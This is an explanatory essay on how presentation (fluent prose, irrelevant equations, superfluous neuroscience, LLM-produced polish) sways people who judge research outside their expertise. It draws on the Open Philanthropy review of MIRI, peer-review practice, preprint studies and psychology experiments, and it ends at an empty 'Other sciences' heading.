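# Presentation effects when people judge research beyond their expertise

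## What does it mean to judge research beyond one's expertise?

People often have to rate technical research that they could not have done themselves and cannot fully check. Funders do this when choosing between applicants, editors when deciding what to publish, and managers when deciding which team gets more staff. They rely largely on what they can see, and some of that (the prose, equations, figures and tone) can change while the research stays the same. Experiments can at least partly show how much such features affect ratings and whether training protects raters from their influence.

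In 2016, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose mathematical research aims to reduce risks from advanced AI. It found the work "especially difficult to evaluate", so it asked MIRI for five recent results and recruited four technical advisers and eight academics to review them. For one paper, it could find only one outside reviewer with the right background. A programme officer, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand why the research might matter. The staff judged that MIRI had made limited progress on problems of limited use, but were "not confident we fully understand MIRI's research". They recommended a grant of $500,000 rather than $1.5 million a year for two years.

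A year later Open Philanthropy raised its support to $3.75 million over three years, mainly because of one very positive review from a researcher whom the machine-learning field regards as outstanding. Most of the advisers' arguments still left the staff sceptical. Nothing suggests that fine writing swayed anyone, and relying on a better-placed judge is sensible. But MIRI had predicted that reviewers with so little time would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, their lack of enthusiasm was little evidence either way.

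### The terms

A *presentation effect* is a change in how people rate research caused by how its authors present it, when the substance stays the same. *Substance* means what the researchers did and found, including their question, method, evidence and reasoning. A *presentation cue* is a visible feature that an author can change without changing the research, such as fluent prose, a decorative equation, tidy formatting or confident wording. The cleanest way to measure the effect is to write two versions of one paper that differ only in presentation, give each to a random half of the judges, and compare the average ratings. If one version also contains a new experiment, the difference in ratings may partly reflect that experiment.

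A *claimed result* is what a paper's authors say they found. It is part of the paper's substance, so it is not a cue in this sense, but a reader may accept it without checking how the authors reached it.

A *field expert* works on the same kind of problem and could check the work given time. An *outside reader* lacks the training to check it but may well be highly educated in another field.

### Expertise as distance

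Whether someone is an expert depends on how close their own work is to the research they are judging, and they can lack the relevant expertise even when the topic is closely related to theirs. *MERIT* (2026), a study of software that matches reviewers to papers, describes a paper on judging video quality with models that link images to text. One candidate reviewer had published on that approach. Another worked on the related topics of image aesthetics and raising the resolution of video, and an earlier matching program scored this second reviewer slightly higher. Expert ratings favoured the first, who knew the paper's central method.

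A person can also have expertise in one aspect of a paper but not in another. In November 2024 a doctoral student in economics at MIT posted a preprint, a paper made public before peer review, which reported that an AI tool had greatly increased discoveries in a materials-science laboratory. The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised it, and Futurism reports that Acemoglu called it "fantastic". The following January, a computer scientist with experience in materials science raised doubts about it, according to the news digest *Radiologists use AI to automate tasks, not jobs*. The two economists then took their own concerns to the university. MIT declared in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data".

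Acemoglu and Autor were field experts on the economics, but they were probably closer to outside readers when judging whether a materials laboratory could have produced such data. MIT has not published the details of its review, so it is hard to know exactly what revealed the paper's problems.

### Correctness, contribution and relevance

A reviewer who gives a paper a single score is usually judging at once whether the work is correct, whether it contributes something the field didn't already know, and whether it is relevant to what people need.

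The reviews of MIRI's papers show that these judgments can differ. A theorem can be correct but trivial, or correct and original but solve a problem that nobody has. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, reproduces many of the reviews with replies in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). One external reviewer noticed that a paper about proof systems that reason about themselves did not seem to include a working checker, which its proposed uses would need, and remarked that non-experts might easily miss this. That remark concerns whether the work supports its intended uses. A reviewer of a different paper called its significance "to a large extent a subjective question". One of the funder's own advisers doubted that logical puzzles of this kind would matter for real AI systems, which the adviser expected to rely more on rules of thumb than on proofs.

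Conferences separate the judgments to some extent. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, has its reviewers rate soundness, presentation, significance and originality separately from 1 to 4, and warns them that "Soundness is distinct from impact". Soundness corresponds to correctness, while originality and most of significance correspond to contribution. ICML has no separate rating for relevance to people's needs, although its guidance on significance mentions practical use. The *reviewer instructions* for L4DC, a conference on machine learning and control, list relevance but define it as "fit to the L4DC community and scope" rather than relevance to people's needs. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, comes closest to assessing those needs. When authors label a paper "Use-Inspired", its reviewers must ask whether the use case arises from the existing needs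 of people outside the NeurIPS community.

From the text alone, a reader can check some of the correctness and not much else. If a paper prints a proof in full, a field expert with enough time can check it, because the text is the evidence. For an experiment, the reader can check whether the design tests the hypothesis and whether the reported numbers support the conclusions, but not whether the authors ran the experiment as they describe it. That takes an *integrity audit*, a check of the paper's claims against its code, logs, data and citations.

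A reader must know the earlier literature to judge a paper's contribution, and the paper's survey of that literature is the authors' own account. A reader must know the people the work should serve to judge its relevance, and the paper offers the authors' motivation. Relevance is the one judgment on which an outside reader may have the advantage. A hospital manager can know better than a machine-learning researcher what the hospital lacks, but still has to take the claimed result on trust before asking whether it would help.

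### How peer review works

In peer review, other researchers judge a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. The word "peer" implies similar competence, but *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) notes that reviewers' knowledge of a paper's specific topic and methods may vary greatly. At a large machine-learning conference, reviewers bid for the papers they would like to read, and three to five reviewers typically review and score each paper. The authors reply, and the reviewers may revise their scores. An area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, then weighs the reviews and makes or recommends a decision. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) describes the aim as finding out whether a submission brings enough value to the community and contributes new knowledge.

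ICML reviewers give each paper an overall recommendation from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), with scores of 4 and above favoring acceptance. An average of 4 doesn't guarantee acceptance, because the acceptance threshold, roughly the average score above which papers tend to get in, differs between research areas. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) tested whether harsher reviewers in some areas explain the differences. It adjusted the ratings to give every area the same mean and spread, but 79% of the variation in acceptance rates between areas remained.

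Reviewers also rate their confidence from 1 to 5. A reviewer at ICML can choose 3, "fairly confident", without having carefully checked the mathematics or other details. A 1 means the review is an educated guess, perhaps about a paper outside the reviewer's area. ICML's 2025 form asked reviewers which proofs and experiments they had checked, but the 2026 form does not. NeurIPS expects reviewers of theory papers to examine the core arguments well enough to trust the results, but not to verify every line. The reviewers of an accepted paper may therefore have checked rather different amounts of it. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) lists some reviewers' lack of expertise and the failure to detect major errors as well-known weaknesses of peer review.

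Workshops are smaller meetings, usually on one theme, that run alongside a main conference and have lower standards for accepting papers. NeurIPS says the ideas in a workshop paper may be only partly supported or still in progress. Acceptance at a workshop is therefore weaker evidence of a paper's quality than acceptance at the main conference.

### Research agendas

Peer review handles one paper at a time, while a funder usually pays for a *research agenda*, the series of questions that a person, group or AI system pursues over time. A paper and the agenda it belongs to can deserve different ratings. Soares conceded that neither of two MIRI papers was particularly compelling on its own, but argued that the way their results fitted together was interesting. A reviewer who reads only one paper cannot see such a connection, or notice an agenda going wrong over a series of respectable papers.

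A research agenda can go wrong in at least two ways. A *drifted agenda* may still produce sound work, but its questions no longer serve the human purposes behind it. An *empty agenda* produces work that looks finished but contains little or no real finding. Checking proofs and data more carefully would help expose an empty agenda but might not reveal a drifted one, since every paper in it could pass. Open Philanthropy in effect allowed for both possibilities in 2016, when it asked separately how relevant MIRI's agenda was and how much progress MIRI had made on it.

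The question has become pressing because of *AI research systems*, software built on language models that chooses questions, runs experiments and writes papers with little or no human help. One of them, The AI Scientist, has already produced a manuscript that scored well enough for acceptance at a workshop. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who worked on the system, looks forward to communities of AI agents in which each discovery builds on the system's own earlier ones (UBC, *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research*, 2026). The software would then decide what to study as well as write the papers, and an early mistake could affect all the research that follows.

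The volume of research already strains people's capacity to read it. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) notes that early-career researchers do much of the reviewing, nearly always unpaid. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that ICML 2026 involved over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. In a social-media post, Hiemstra (2026) put submissions to ICLR 2027 at 60,000.

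Cutts (2026) reports in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* that the preprint server arXiv now limits individuals to two submissions a month. Jones (2026) discusses the cap in the context of a surge of low-quality AI output in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?*. In *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, Turner (2026) describes a journal that returned a manuscript unread because it was short of reviewers. These counts do not separate papers that AI systems wrote alone from papers that people wrote with or without AI help, though the distinction may not matter much to a reviewer with limited time.

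### Easy reading and hard reading

A judge who lacks the time or training to check a paper still forms an impression of it, influenced partly by *processing fluency*, the ease with which a person takes in information. *Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (Schwarz, 2018) lists five things people consider when they judge whether a claim is true: whether it fits what they know, is coherent, has supporting evidence, is accepted by others and comes from a credible source. They can work through the details of each or go by how easy the claim is to process, and ease favours acceptance on all five: "when thoughts flow smoothly, people nod along". In an experiment reported in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999), 229 undergraduates judged 32 statements that a certain city lies in a certain country. They called statements true more often when the words appeared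 in a colour that stood out well from the white background. The colour has no bearing on whether a statement is true, so the experiment demonstrates the effect clearly, but judging a one-line statement is very different from judging a technical paper.

Obscure writing can also impress readers. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber calls readers' tendency to "judge profound what they have failed to grasp" the *guru effect*. Sperber (2010), in *The Guru Effect*, attributes it to how trust guides interpretation. Readers who trust an author expect the text to be worth the effort, so when they can't understand a passage, they tend to assume that the thought is deep rather than that the writing is bad. Sperber argues that this can escalate across a whole population of readers, because admiration adds to the author's authority, and greater authority makes the next obscure passage seem even deeper.

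Fluency predicts that a clearer version of a paper will get better ratings, while the guru effect predicts that a murkier one sometimes will. A judge therefore cannot correct for presentation just by marking down whatever reads smoothly. Both effects may also raise the same paper's rating, if easy prose surrounds a core that the reader cannot follow. Sperber's account of the guru effect seems to require an author with a reputation, so it may not apply to anonymous conference submissions. But mathematics may lend a paper some authority even when the author is unknown. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) raised the average rating of research abstracts by adding an equation that made no sense in context.

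## When is polish a fair guide to quality?

Rating a well-written paper more highly may be sensible. An author who is careful with experiments is probably careful with sentences too, and fluent prose, consistent notation and clean figures used to take work that a careless author was less likely to do. So a reader who couldn't check the research could still learn a little about its quality from the paper's *polish*, meaning how fluent, tidy and professional it looks. Polish may no longer be a good guide, because large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT, have made it easy to produce.

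### Writing as a signal

Economists call this kind of evidence a *signal*. In Michael Spence's 1973 theory, a signal is informative because it is easier for good candidates to produce than for bad ones. Anyone could put more effort into a job application, but the effort is worthwhile only for the more able, so an employer can learn something about ability from the effort an application shows.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested the theory on Freelancer.com, where employers post small coding jobs and workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. They scored how closely each proposal fitted the job post and used click data to measure how long the worker had spent on it. Before LLMs spread, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation more closely raised the worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs priced from $30 to $250.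 Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. Once LLMs were in wide use, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted success.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated the market without the written signal. In that simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Other visible facts, such as a worker's reputation on the site, were a poor substitute because they explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

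Unlike a job application, a research paper contains much of the evidence needed to judge it. A field expert can examine that evidence and so relies less on signals such as polish. An outside reader is more like the employer, who has to choose a candidate before seeing any code.

### A model with two readers

A small model shows how much the two kinds of reader should rely on polish. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real papers.

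Let a paper's true quality be *q*, which varies across papers with mean 0 and variance 1. The reader never sees *q*. Reading the paper gives a noisy impression of its substance, *s*, which equals *q* plus a random error with variance *a*. It also gives an impression of its polish, *p*, which equals *q* plus a separate random error with variance *b*. If all of these follow normal distributions, the best estimate of quality (the one with the smallest average squared error) is

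(*s*/*a* + *p*/*b*) / (1 + 1/*a* + 1/*b*)

Impressions with less error get more weight. The 1 in the denominator represents the reader's prior knowledge that the average paper scores 0, and it pulls every estimate toward 0.

Suppose a weak paper has excellent presentation, so that *s* = −1 and *p* = 2, and let *b* = 1. A field expert reads substance accurately, with *a* = 0.25, and estimates the paper's quality as (−4 + 2)/6, or −0.33. An outside reader reads substance less accurately, with *a* = 4, and estimates (−0.25 + 2)/2.25, or +0.78. Both have made the best use of what they could see, but the expert thinks the paper is below average and the outside reader thinks it is well above average.

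If polish no longer carries any information about quality, the terms containing *b* drop out, and the best estimates become −4/5 for the expert and −0.25/1.25 for the outside reader.

| | Field expert (*a* = 0.25) | Outside reader (*a* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Polish informative (*b* = 1) | −0.33 | +0.78 |
| Polish uninformative | −0.80 | −0.20 |

The outside reader's weighting of polish was rational while polish was linked to quality. Without that link, even an outside reader who adjusts perfectly is left with much more uncertainty, measured as the variance of *q* given what they have seen. It rises from 0.44 to 0.80, where 1 would mean knowing nothing about the paper. The expert's uncertainty rises only from 0.17 to 0.20.

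Readers do worse if they fail to adjust. If papers still vary as much in polish as before, but for reasons unrelated to quality, an outside reader who keeps the old weights has an average squared error of about 1.23, compared with 1 for giving every paper the average rating. An expert who keeps the old weights has an error of 0.28.

The model also affects how to interpret experiments on presentation effects. In one trial, economists rated papers with and without language editing, unaware that the experimenters had deliberately varied polish independently of quality. Any difference in ratings between the two versions shows how much weight the readers put on polish. Whether that weight is too large depends on how well polish tracks quality in the papers they normally read.

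People seem able to adjust in some settings. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, also studied Freelancer.com and found that the correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks fell by 52% after the site introduced an AI writing tool. The fall was immediate and was larger among experienced employers. But *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, even though AI writing is common. Reviewers and funders may well adjust more slowly than employers, because someone who hires a coder soon learns whether the code works, while a reviewer or funder may wait years to learn whether a paper was any good, if they ever do.

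### Polished mediocrity

Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, argue that the link between polish and quality has already weakened in science. They use "vibe researching" to mean research in which a person chooses the question and judges the output while AI agents search the literature, write the code, run the analysis and draft the text. These agents write fluently and format neatly by default, whatever the subject. Readers used to be able to take a rough manuscript as a sign that little work lay behind it, and a finished one as at least some evidence that its author had spent time thinking about it. If an agent can give a hasty study with thin results the same confident prose, clean figures and tidy references as a serious one, readers lose both signs. Feng and Liu call the result "polished mediocrity".

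They also expect the effort of writing to affect which ideas researchers pursue. Few researchers would spend six months on a dull idea, but many might spend a weekend on one. They worry that the extra papers will be technically correct but unexciting, and so harder to turn away than obviously bad ones.

Their perspective article offers no data on this point, and they predict only that polish will become uninformative. But the largest study of the question found that one feature of sophisticated writing is now associated with worse outcomes in LLM-assisted papers.

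### Two million preprints

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, December 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues analysed 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024, drawn from arXiv (mathematics, physics, computer science and other fields), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). They also analysed 28,000 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2024.

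They had no record of who had used an LLM, so they estimated LLM use from word choice. They took abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and counted how often each word appeared in the originals and in the rewrites. For each later abstract, they calculated the mix of human and LLM text that best explained its wording. They classed a paper as LLM-assisted if the estimated LLM share was above 10% (15% for ICLR). On a sample of arXiv papers, these estimates correlated at 0.64 with those of GPTZero, a commercial detector.

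They then compared the change in each author's monthly output after a first LLM-assisted paper with the output of authors who never had one. Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN relative to non-adopters. The rise was smallest (23.7%) for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries who posted on arXiv, and largest (89.3%) for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions who posted on bioRxiv.

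These figures depend on the detection threshold. When Kusumegi and colleagues raised it to 50%, the estimates fell to 20.1%, 15.8% and 42.5%. They think the stricter threshold misses light users and so makes the comparison group look more productive than it should. The estimates may also be biased upward, because an author has to post a paper to count as an adopter, and prolific authors have more chances to do so.

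The study measured writing complexity by reversing the Flesch Reading Ease score, a standard formula based on sentence length and syllables per word. LLM-assisted abstracts were more complex on average. Papers with more complex abstracts were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they had no detected LLM use, but less likely if they were LLM-assisted. ICLR reviewers' scores followed the same pattern. The pattern also held for promotional words and clauses built on "-ing" verbs, though the difference was much smaller for sentence length alone.

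Both relationships are weak. After adjusting for field and month of posting, 20 extra points of complexity, on a scale where abstracts span roughly 100, are associated with about 4% higher odds of publication for unassisted arXiv papers and about 4% lower odds for assisted ones. At ICLR, where scores run from 1 to 10, the same difference is associated with scores about 0.1 higher for unassisted papers and about 0.06 lower for assisted ones. In the model, *b* for this feature was probably far above 1 even before LLMs, so a sensible reader would never have given complexity much weight. Polish as a whole may have been a better guide to quality than word length was.

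### Was the research actually worse?

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex LLM text "often disguises weak scientific contributions". Their data fit that conclusion but don't establish it, mainly because of how they measured quality. They judged preprints by whether they had been published in a peer-reviewed venue by June 2024, which reviewers decide after seeing the writing. If reviewers had come to dislike prose that sounds like ChatGPT, the papers with the most of it would be published less often even if the research was just as good. And if complex human writing impresses reviewers, some of the advantage of complex papers written without an LLM may itself be a presentation effect. The ICLR scores have the same problem.

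A smaller problem is that no preprint in this part of the study had more than about 18 months to get published, and the most recent had almost no time. Comparing papers posted in the same month helps, unless LLM-assisted papers tend to go to slower journals. Another is that the matching of SSRN preprints to published papers missed some. In a manual check of 50 apparently unpublished preprints, five had been published.

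Complexity is also an odd proxy for polish, since many people would call hard-to-read text bad writing. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, treat a low Flesch score as a sign of poor prose. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) scored NeurIPS abstracts from 1987 to 2024 with both traditional readability formulas and six LLM judges. The abstracts got steadily harder to read according to the formulas, but the LLMs rated them about as readable as ever until 2022 and more readable after that. LLM-assisted text may therefore score as hard to read on a formula and still feel smooth.

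Even the direction of the older relationship between writing complexity and success is uncertain. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) found that, among ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025, easier writing had a slight advantage before ChatGPT, when essentially all of the papers were human-written. Kusumegi and colleagues found the opposite for unassisted papers from 2023 onward. In the ICLR submissions, the advantage moved to somewhat harder writing in 2024 and 2025. The most secure finding is that complexity related to success differently in assisted and unassisted papers, which was true in all four of Kusumegi and colleagues' datasets.

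Gartenberg and colleagues provide a useful check because they edit *Organization Science* and could see papers that were never published. They ran a different detector, Pangram, on 6,957 submissions. Since ChatGPT's release, editors had rejected without review 43.7% of papers whose abstracts had little or no AI writing, and 69.6% of those whose abstracts were mostly AI-written. They invited revisions of 11.9% of the first group and 3.2% of the second. The editors probably didn't know which abstracts were AI-written, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for readability. When they compared papers by the same author, though, AI use was no longer a statistically significant predictor of the decision.

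This suggests why the relationship could reverse instead of just disappearing. If authors with weaker work rely more on LLMs, then prose that sounds strongly like an LLM's becomes a sign of weaker work, even if using the LLM didn't harm the research. A reader who marked such papers down a little would be right on average, but unfair to some authors.

### The penalty on second-language writers

Polish has always taken some authors more effort than others. Suppose writing in a second language lowers a paper's polish by one unit but leaves the research unchanged. With the earlier numbers, and polish still informative, the field expert's estimate falls by 0.17 and the outside reader's by 0.44. A reader who knew the author's circumstances could correct for this, but anonymous review is meant to hide them.

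A fair amount of evidence suggests that the penalty is real. *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* reports a survey in which, among researchers who had published one paper in English, 38.1% of those from countries with moderate English proficiency said a journal had rejected their work because of the writing, compared with 35.9% of those from low-proficiency countries and 14.4% of native speakers. *Science over language* reports that researchers from low-proficiency countries take 51% longer to write an article.

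Authors can be wrong about why a journal rejected them. *Disadvantages in preparing and publishing scientific papers* found that 43.5% of the Colombian researchers it surveyed had faced rejection or revisions over their English, but it notes that researchers still dispute whether reviewers are biased. *Style over Substance?* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment that changed only the English of abstracts. The versions that read as non-native received lower ratings, though the evidence was preliminary.

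LLMs remove much of this burden, so the loss of polish as a signal of quality is partly a gain in fairness. In Kusumegi and colleagues' data, output grew most among the authors likely to find English hardest. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) likewise found that the productivity gap between English-speaking and other countries narrowed as AI use rose. But access to the tools is uneven, as *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) points out, and researchers with better tools may gain a new advantage.

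Some of the extra work also passes peer review. Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025), in *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, followed 107,418 social and behavioural scientists and counted only peer-reviewed articles. By 2025, those whose titles and abstracts showed signs of AI writing were publishing 72% more than similar colleagues, with the largest gains among early-career researchers and in countries whose languages are furthest from English. The average standing of the journals they published in rose by about 1%. That average would probably have fallen if AI had mainly helped people package weak work. Reviewers also decided which of these articles were published, so the result is open to the same objection as the *Science* paper's, but it is some evidence against the most pessimistic reading of that paper.

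In the model, whether polish remains a fair guide to quality depends on what the LLM supplies. If it only corrects the English, it removes a difference that had nothing to do with quality, and polish could even become a better guide to how carefully the author thought. If it also supplies the structure and the argument, polish no longer shows that care. A reader can't easily tell which kind of help an author had, since the same tool provides both.

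It is less clear that reviewers now treat second-language writers better. *You Cannot Sound Like GPT* (Lepp and Smith, 2025) examined how reviewers criticised the clarity of writing in almost 80,000 ICLR reviews, and found a bias against authors at institutions in countries where English is less widely spoken. The bias changed only a little after ChatGPT arrived. According to Stanford HAI's *How Language Bias Persists in Scientific Publishing Despite AI Tools*, reviewers may now take LLM-style prose as a clue to where an author comes from. At *Organization Science*, teams based entirely outside the main English-speaking countries had a higher rate of rejection without review, and using AI did not reduce it.

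Journals are writing new rules about AI use, but Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can't trust the prose may also rely more on authors' reputations and institutions. Employers on Freelancer.com made a similar shift from cover letters to work histories. In science, relying on reputation would disadvantage early-career researchers and people at little-known universities, including many whom LLMs had just helped.

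## What impresses readers from outside a field?

An author can also make research look better by adding something such as an equation, a sentence about the brain or a chart. An outside reader may not notice that the addition is irrelevant. Since 2008, psychologists have tested several such additions, mostly on students and people recruited online. Some raise ratings fairly reliably, while others that once seemed to have a strong effect have little or none.

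### A meaningless equation

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics to social science and came to suspect that some researchers there used mathematics mainly to look impressive. To test whether this works, Eriksson recruited 200 American adults through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All said they had a postgraduate degree and had read research reports. Each read two abstracts from well-cited papers, one about food sharing among the Meriam people of the Torres Strait and one about how a criminal record affects job seekers, and rated the quality of each study from 0 to 100.

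Eriksson showed each participant two abstracts, adding a sentence to the end of one, chosen at random, and leaving the other as published. The added sentence presented a mathematical model of "sequential effects" with an equation taken from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither original abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the equation's symbols could stand for.

Eriksson subtracted each person's rating of the abstract without the equation from their rating of the one with it. Half of the participants saw the equation in one abstract and half saw it in the other, so a general preference for one topic largely cancels out. The equation raised ratings by 4.7 points on average, but the gain depended on what people had studied. The ranges below follow from Eriksson's reported averages and standard deviations.

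| Field of degree | People | Average gain from the equation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −6 to 3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −6 to 12 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2 to 11 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5 to 22 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 2 to 8 |

The gain from the equation is modest compared with how much people's ratings varied (the standard deviation was 21 points), and many people preferred the abstract without it. The largest gain comes from a group of only 31 people. People with technical degrees showed no sign of being impressed, although a gain of two or three points for them is still consistent with the data.

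General research experience didn't seem to help. People who had read more than 100 research reports were at least as impressed by the equation as those who had read between 10 and 100. But few participants were researchers at the level of a typical peer reviewer. A master's was the highest degree for 88% of them, and 12% had a doctorate. They earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work. A funder who had the full paper and an afternoon to read it might judge the research better.

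Eriksson also didn't test why the fields differed. Mathematical training is the obvious explanation, since it would help a reader see that the equation had nothing to do with the abstract, but the experiment can't separate its effect from other ways in which people who choose technical degrees may differ. Nobody seems to have published a replication in the 14 years since, so the result rests on one online sample, one equation and two abstracts.

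### Mathematics in published papers

Researchers have long suspected that the same thing happens in real papers. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticized "mathiness", the economist Paul Romer's term, by which they meant mathematics that impresses or confuses readers instead of clarifying, often because the paper doesn't explain how its formal claims relate to its informal ones. Early in Lipton's doctorate, an experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations. The colleague didn't approve of this but thought it was how reviewing worked.

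One example of unnecessary mathematics in "Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" is the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks. That paper included a theorem about convex problems, which are simpler than the problems Adam was mainly meant for. Other researchers later showed that the proof was wrong. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote "Troubling Trends", also admitted that one of his own earlier papers discussed theory with limited relevance to its algorithm, which might have given readers a sense of depth.

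A more serious case comes from psychology, where in 2005 Barbara Fredrickson and Marcial Losada used differential equations to argue that people flourish when their positive emotions outnumber their negative ones by about 2.9 to 1. Eight years later, *The complex dynamics of wishful thinking* (2013) criticised this use of the equations and proposed a checklist for deciding when differential equations are valid in such work.

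These cases show that unnecessary or unjustified mathematics can get through peer review, but not that it helped the papers get accepted. Adam worked well in practice, so reviewers might have accepted the paper without the theorem. Lipton and Steinhardt offered their essay as a contribution to a debate and didn't measure how reviewers respond to equations.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

Psychologists have much more evidence about the effect of irrelevant neuroscience. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues wrote explanations for 18 psychological findings and asked people how satisfying the explanations were. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble imagining the point of view of someone who knows less, while the bad one just restated the finding. Some versions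 also cited brain scans to attribute the curse to circuitry in the frontal lobes, which added nothing to either explanation.

In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) had 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts rate good and bad explanations, some of which included irrelevant neuroscience. All three groups preferred the good explanations. The irrelevant neuroscience raised novices' and students' ratings of the bad explanations, but not experts'. Experts found good explanations less satisfying when they included it. Taking a course in the subject was therefore not enough to stop irrelevant neuroscience from influencing the students, although there were only 22 of them.

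Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, pointed out some design problems in the original experiment. The versions with neuroscience were longer, and the extra words interrupted the explanation and changed its grammar, which may have made it harder to notice that a bad explanation was circular. They ran four new experiments with 385 students and put the irrelevant sentence at the end.

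The effect persisted in both experiments. In the first, adding neuroscience raised ratings by 0.88 points on a seven-point scale, more than the 0.70-point difference between good explanations and circular ones. In the second, it raised ratings by 0.48 points compared with no addition, and by 0.31 compared with an irrelevant sentence of similar length about social science. Students in the second experiment who did well on logic puzzles were better at telling good explanations from circular ones, but they were about as susceptible to the neuroscience as the other students.

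Fernandez-Duque and colleagues also tried irrelevant sentences from genetics, physics, mathematics and other "hard" sciences. These scored slightly higher than social science sentences, by 0.20 points, but neuroscience sentences scored 0.33 points higher still, so the prestige of natural science can explain only part of the effect. The researchers suggest that people think of the brain as the best explanation of anything mental, so a sentence about it seems to explain a psychological finding even when it doesn't. If they are right, the result is weaker evidence about technical language in general, because an irrelevant sentence might impress readers only if it mentions what they already believe is the real cause.

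Other researchers have found the effect too. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports five replications that used bad explanations, with 797 people in total. Combined with the original result, they showed an average gain of 0.40 points out of seven (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.57). Väth and colleagues cite a later meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild but highly significant effect among laypeople.

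Väth and colleagues' own preregistered experiment (they published their plan in advance) had 430 participants, ranging from people without a high school diploma to neuroscience professors. Adding irrelevant neuroscience to explanations raised their ratings mostly among participants with less expertise, and experts rated bad explanations lower when they contained it. But the experts were not especially good at recognising bad explanations, and some people with years in academia rated a circular explanation 2 or 3 on a scale from −3 to 3. Across all participants, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, a small gap considering that the bad ones explained nothing.

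The effect also varies greatly with the material. Väth and colleagues report that one of them had used the curse-of-knowledge example since 2008 in a class for biology and biochemistry students, and had collected ratings from 887 students. Adding neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 on a scale from −2 to 2, and made almost no difference to the bad one. The yearly groups differed so much that this pattern became clear only after about 400 students, so any single small experiment on a presentation cue could easily give a misleading result.

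People's existing opinions also affect their judgments. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, Scurich and Shniderman (2014) gave participants a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. Participants judged the study sound when its result agreed with what they already believed, and rated it poorly when it didn't. Some material that seems irrelevant may also be evidence. The psychology writer Christian Jarrett raised this objection to a study that extended the effect to popular articles about education. He argued that the added neuroscience came from real studies and arguably supported the articles' claims.

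### Longer explanations

In an experiment with 322 people, *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) found that readers were more satisfied with longer explanations and, independently, with ones that mentioned neuroscience. Padding can also impress judges who know the field. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), uselessly lengthened reviews of papers scored 4.29 on average, against 3.73 for the originals.

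Comparing explanations side by side helps people judge them, but neuroscience can still mislead them. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes a further experiment in which Weisberg and colleagues showed participants a good and a bad explanation together. Participants usually picked the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. A plain mention of the brain was enough to produce this effect, and technical terms such as "fMRI" did not strengthen it.

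Longer explanations may impress readers partly because they seem to offer more reasons. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites evidence that people prefer explanations with more causes, and those that also name the phenomenon, even if the name explains nothing.

### Other sciences

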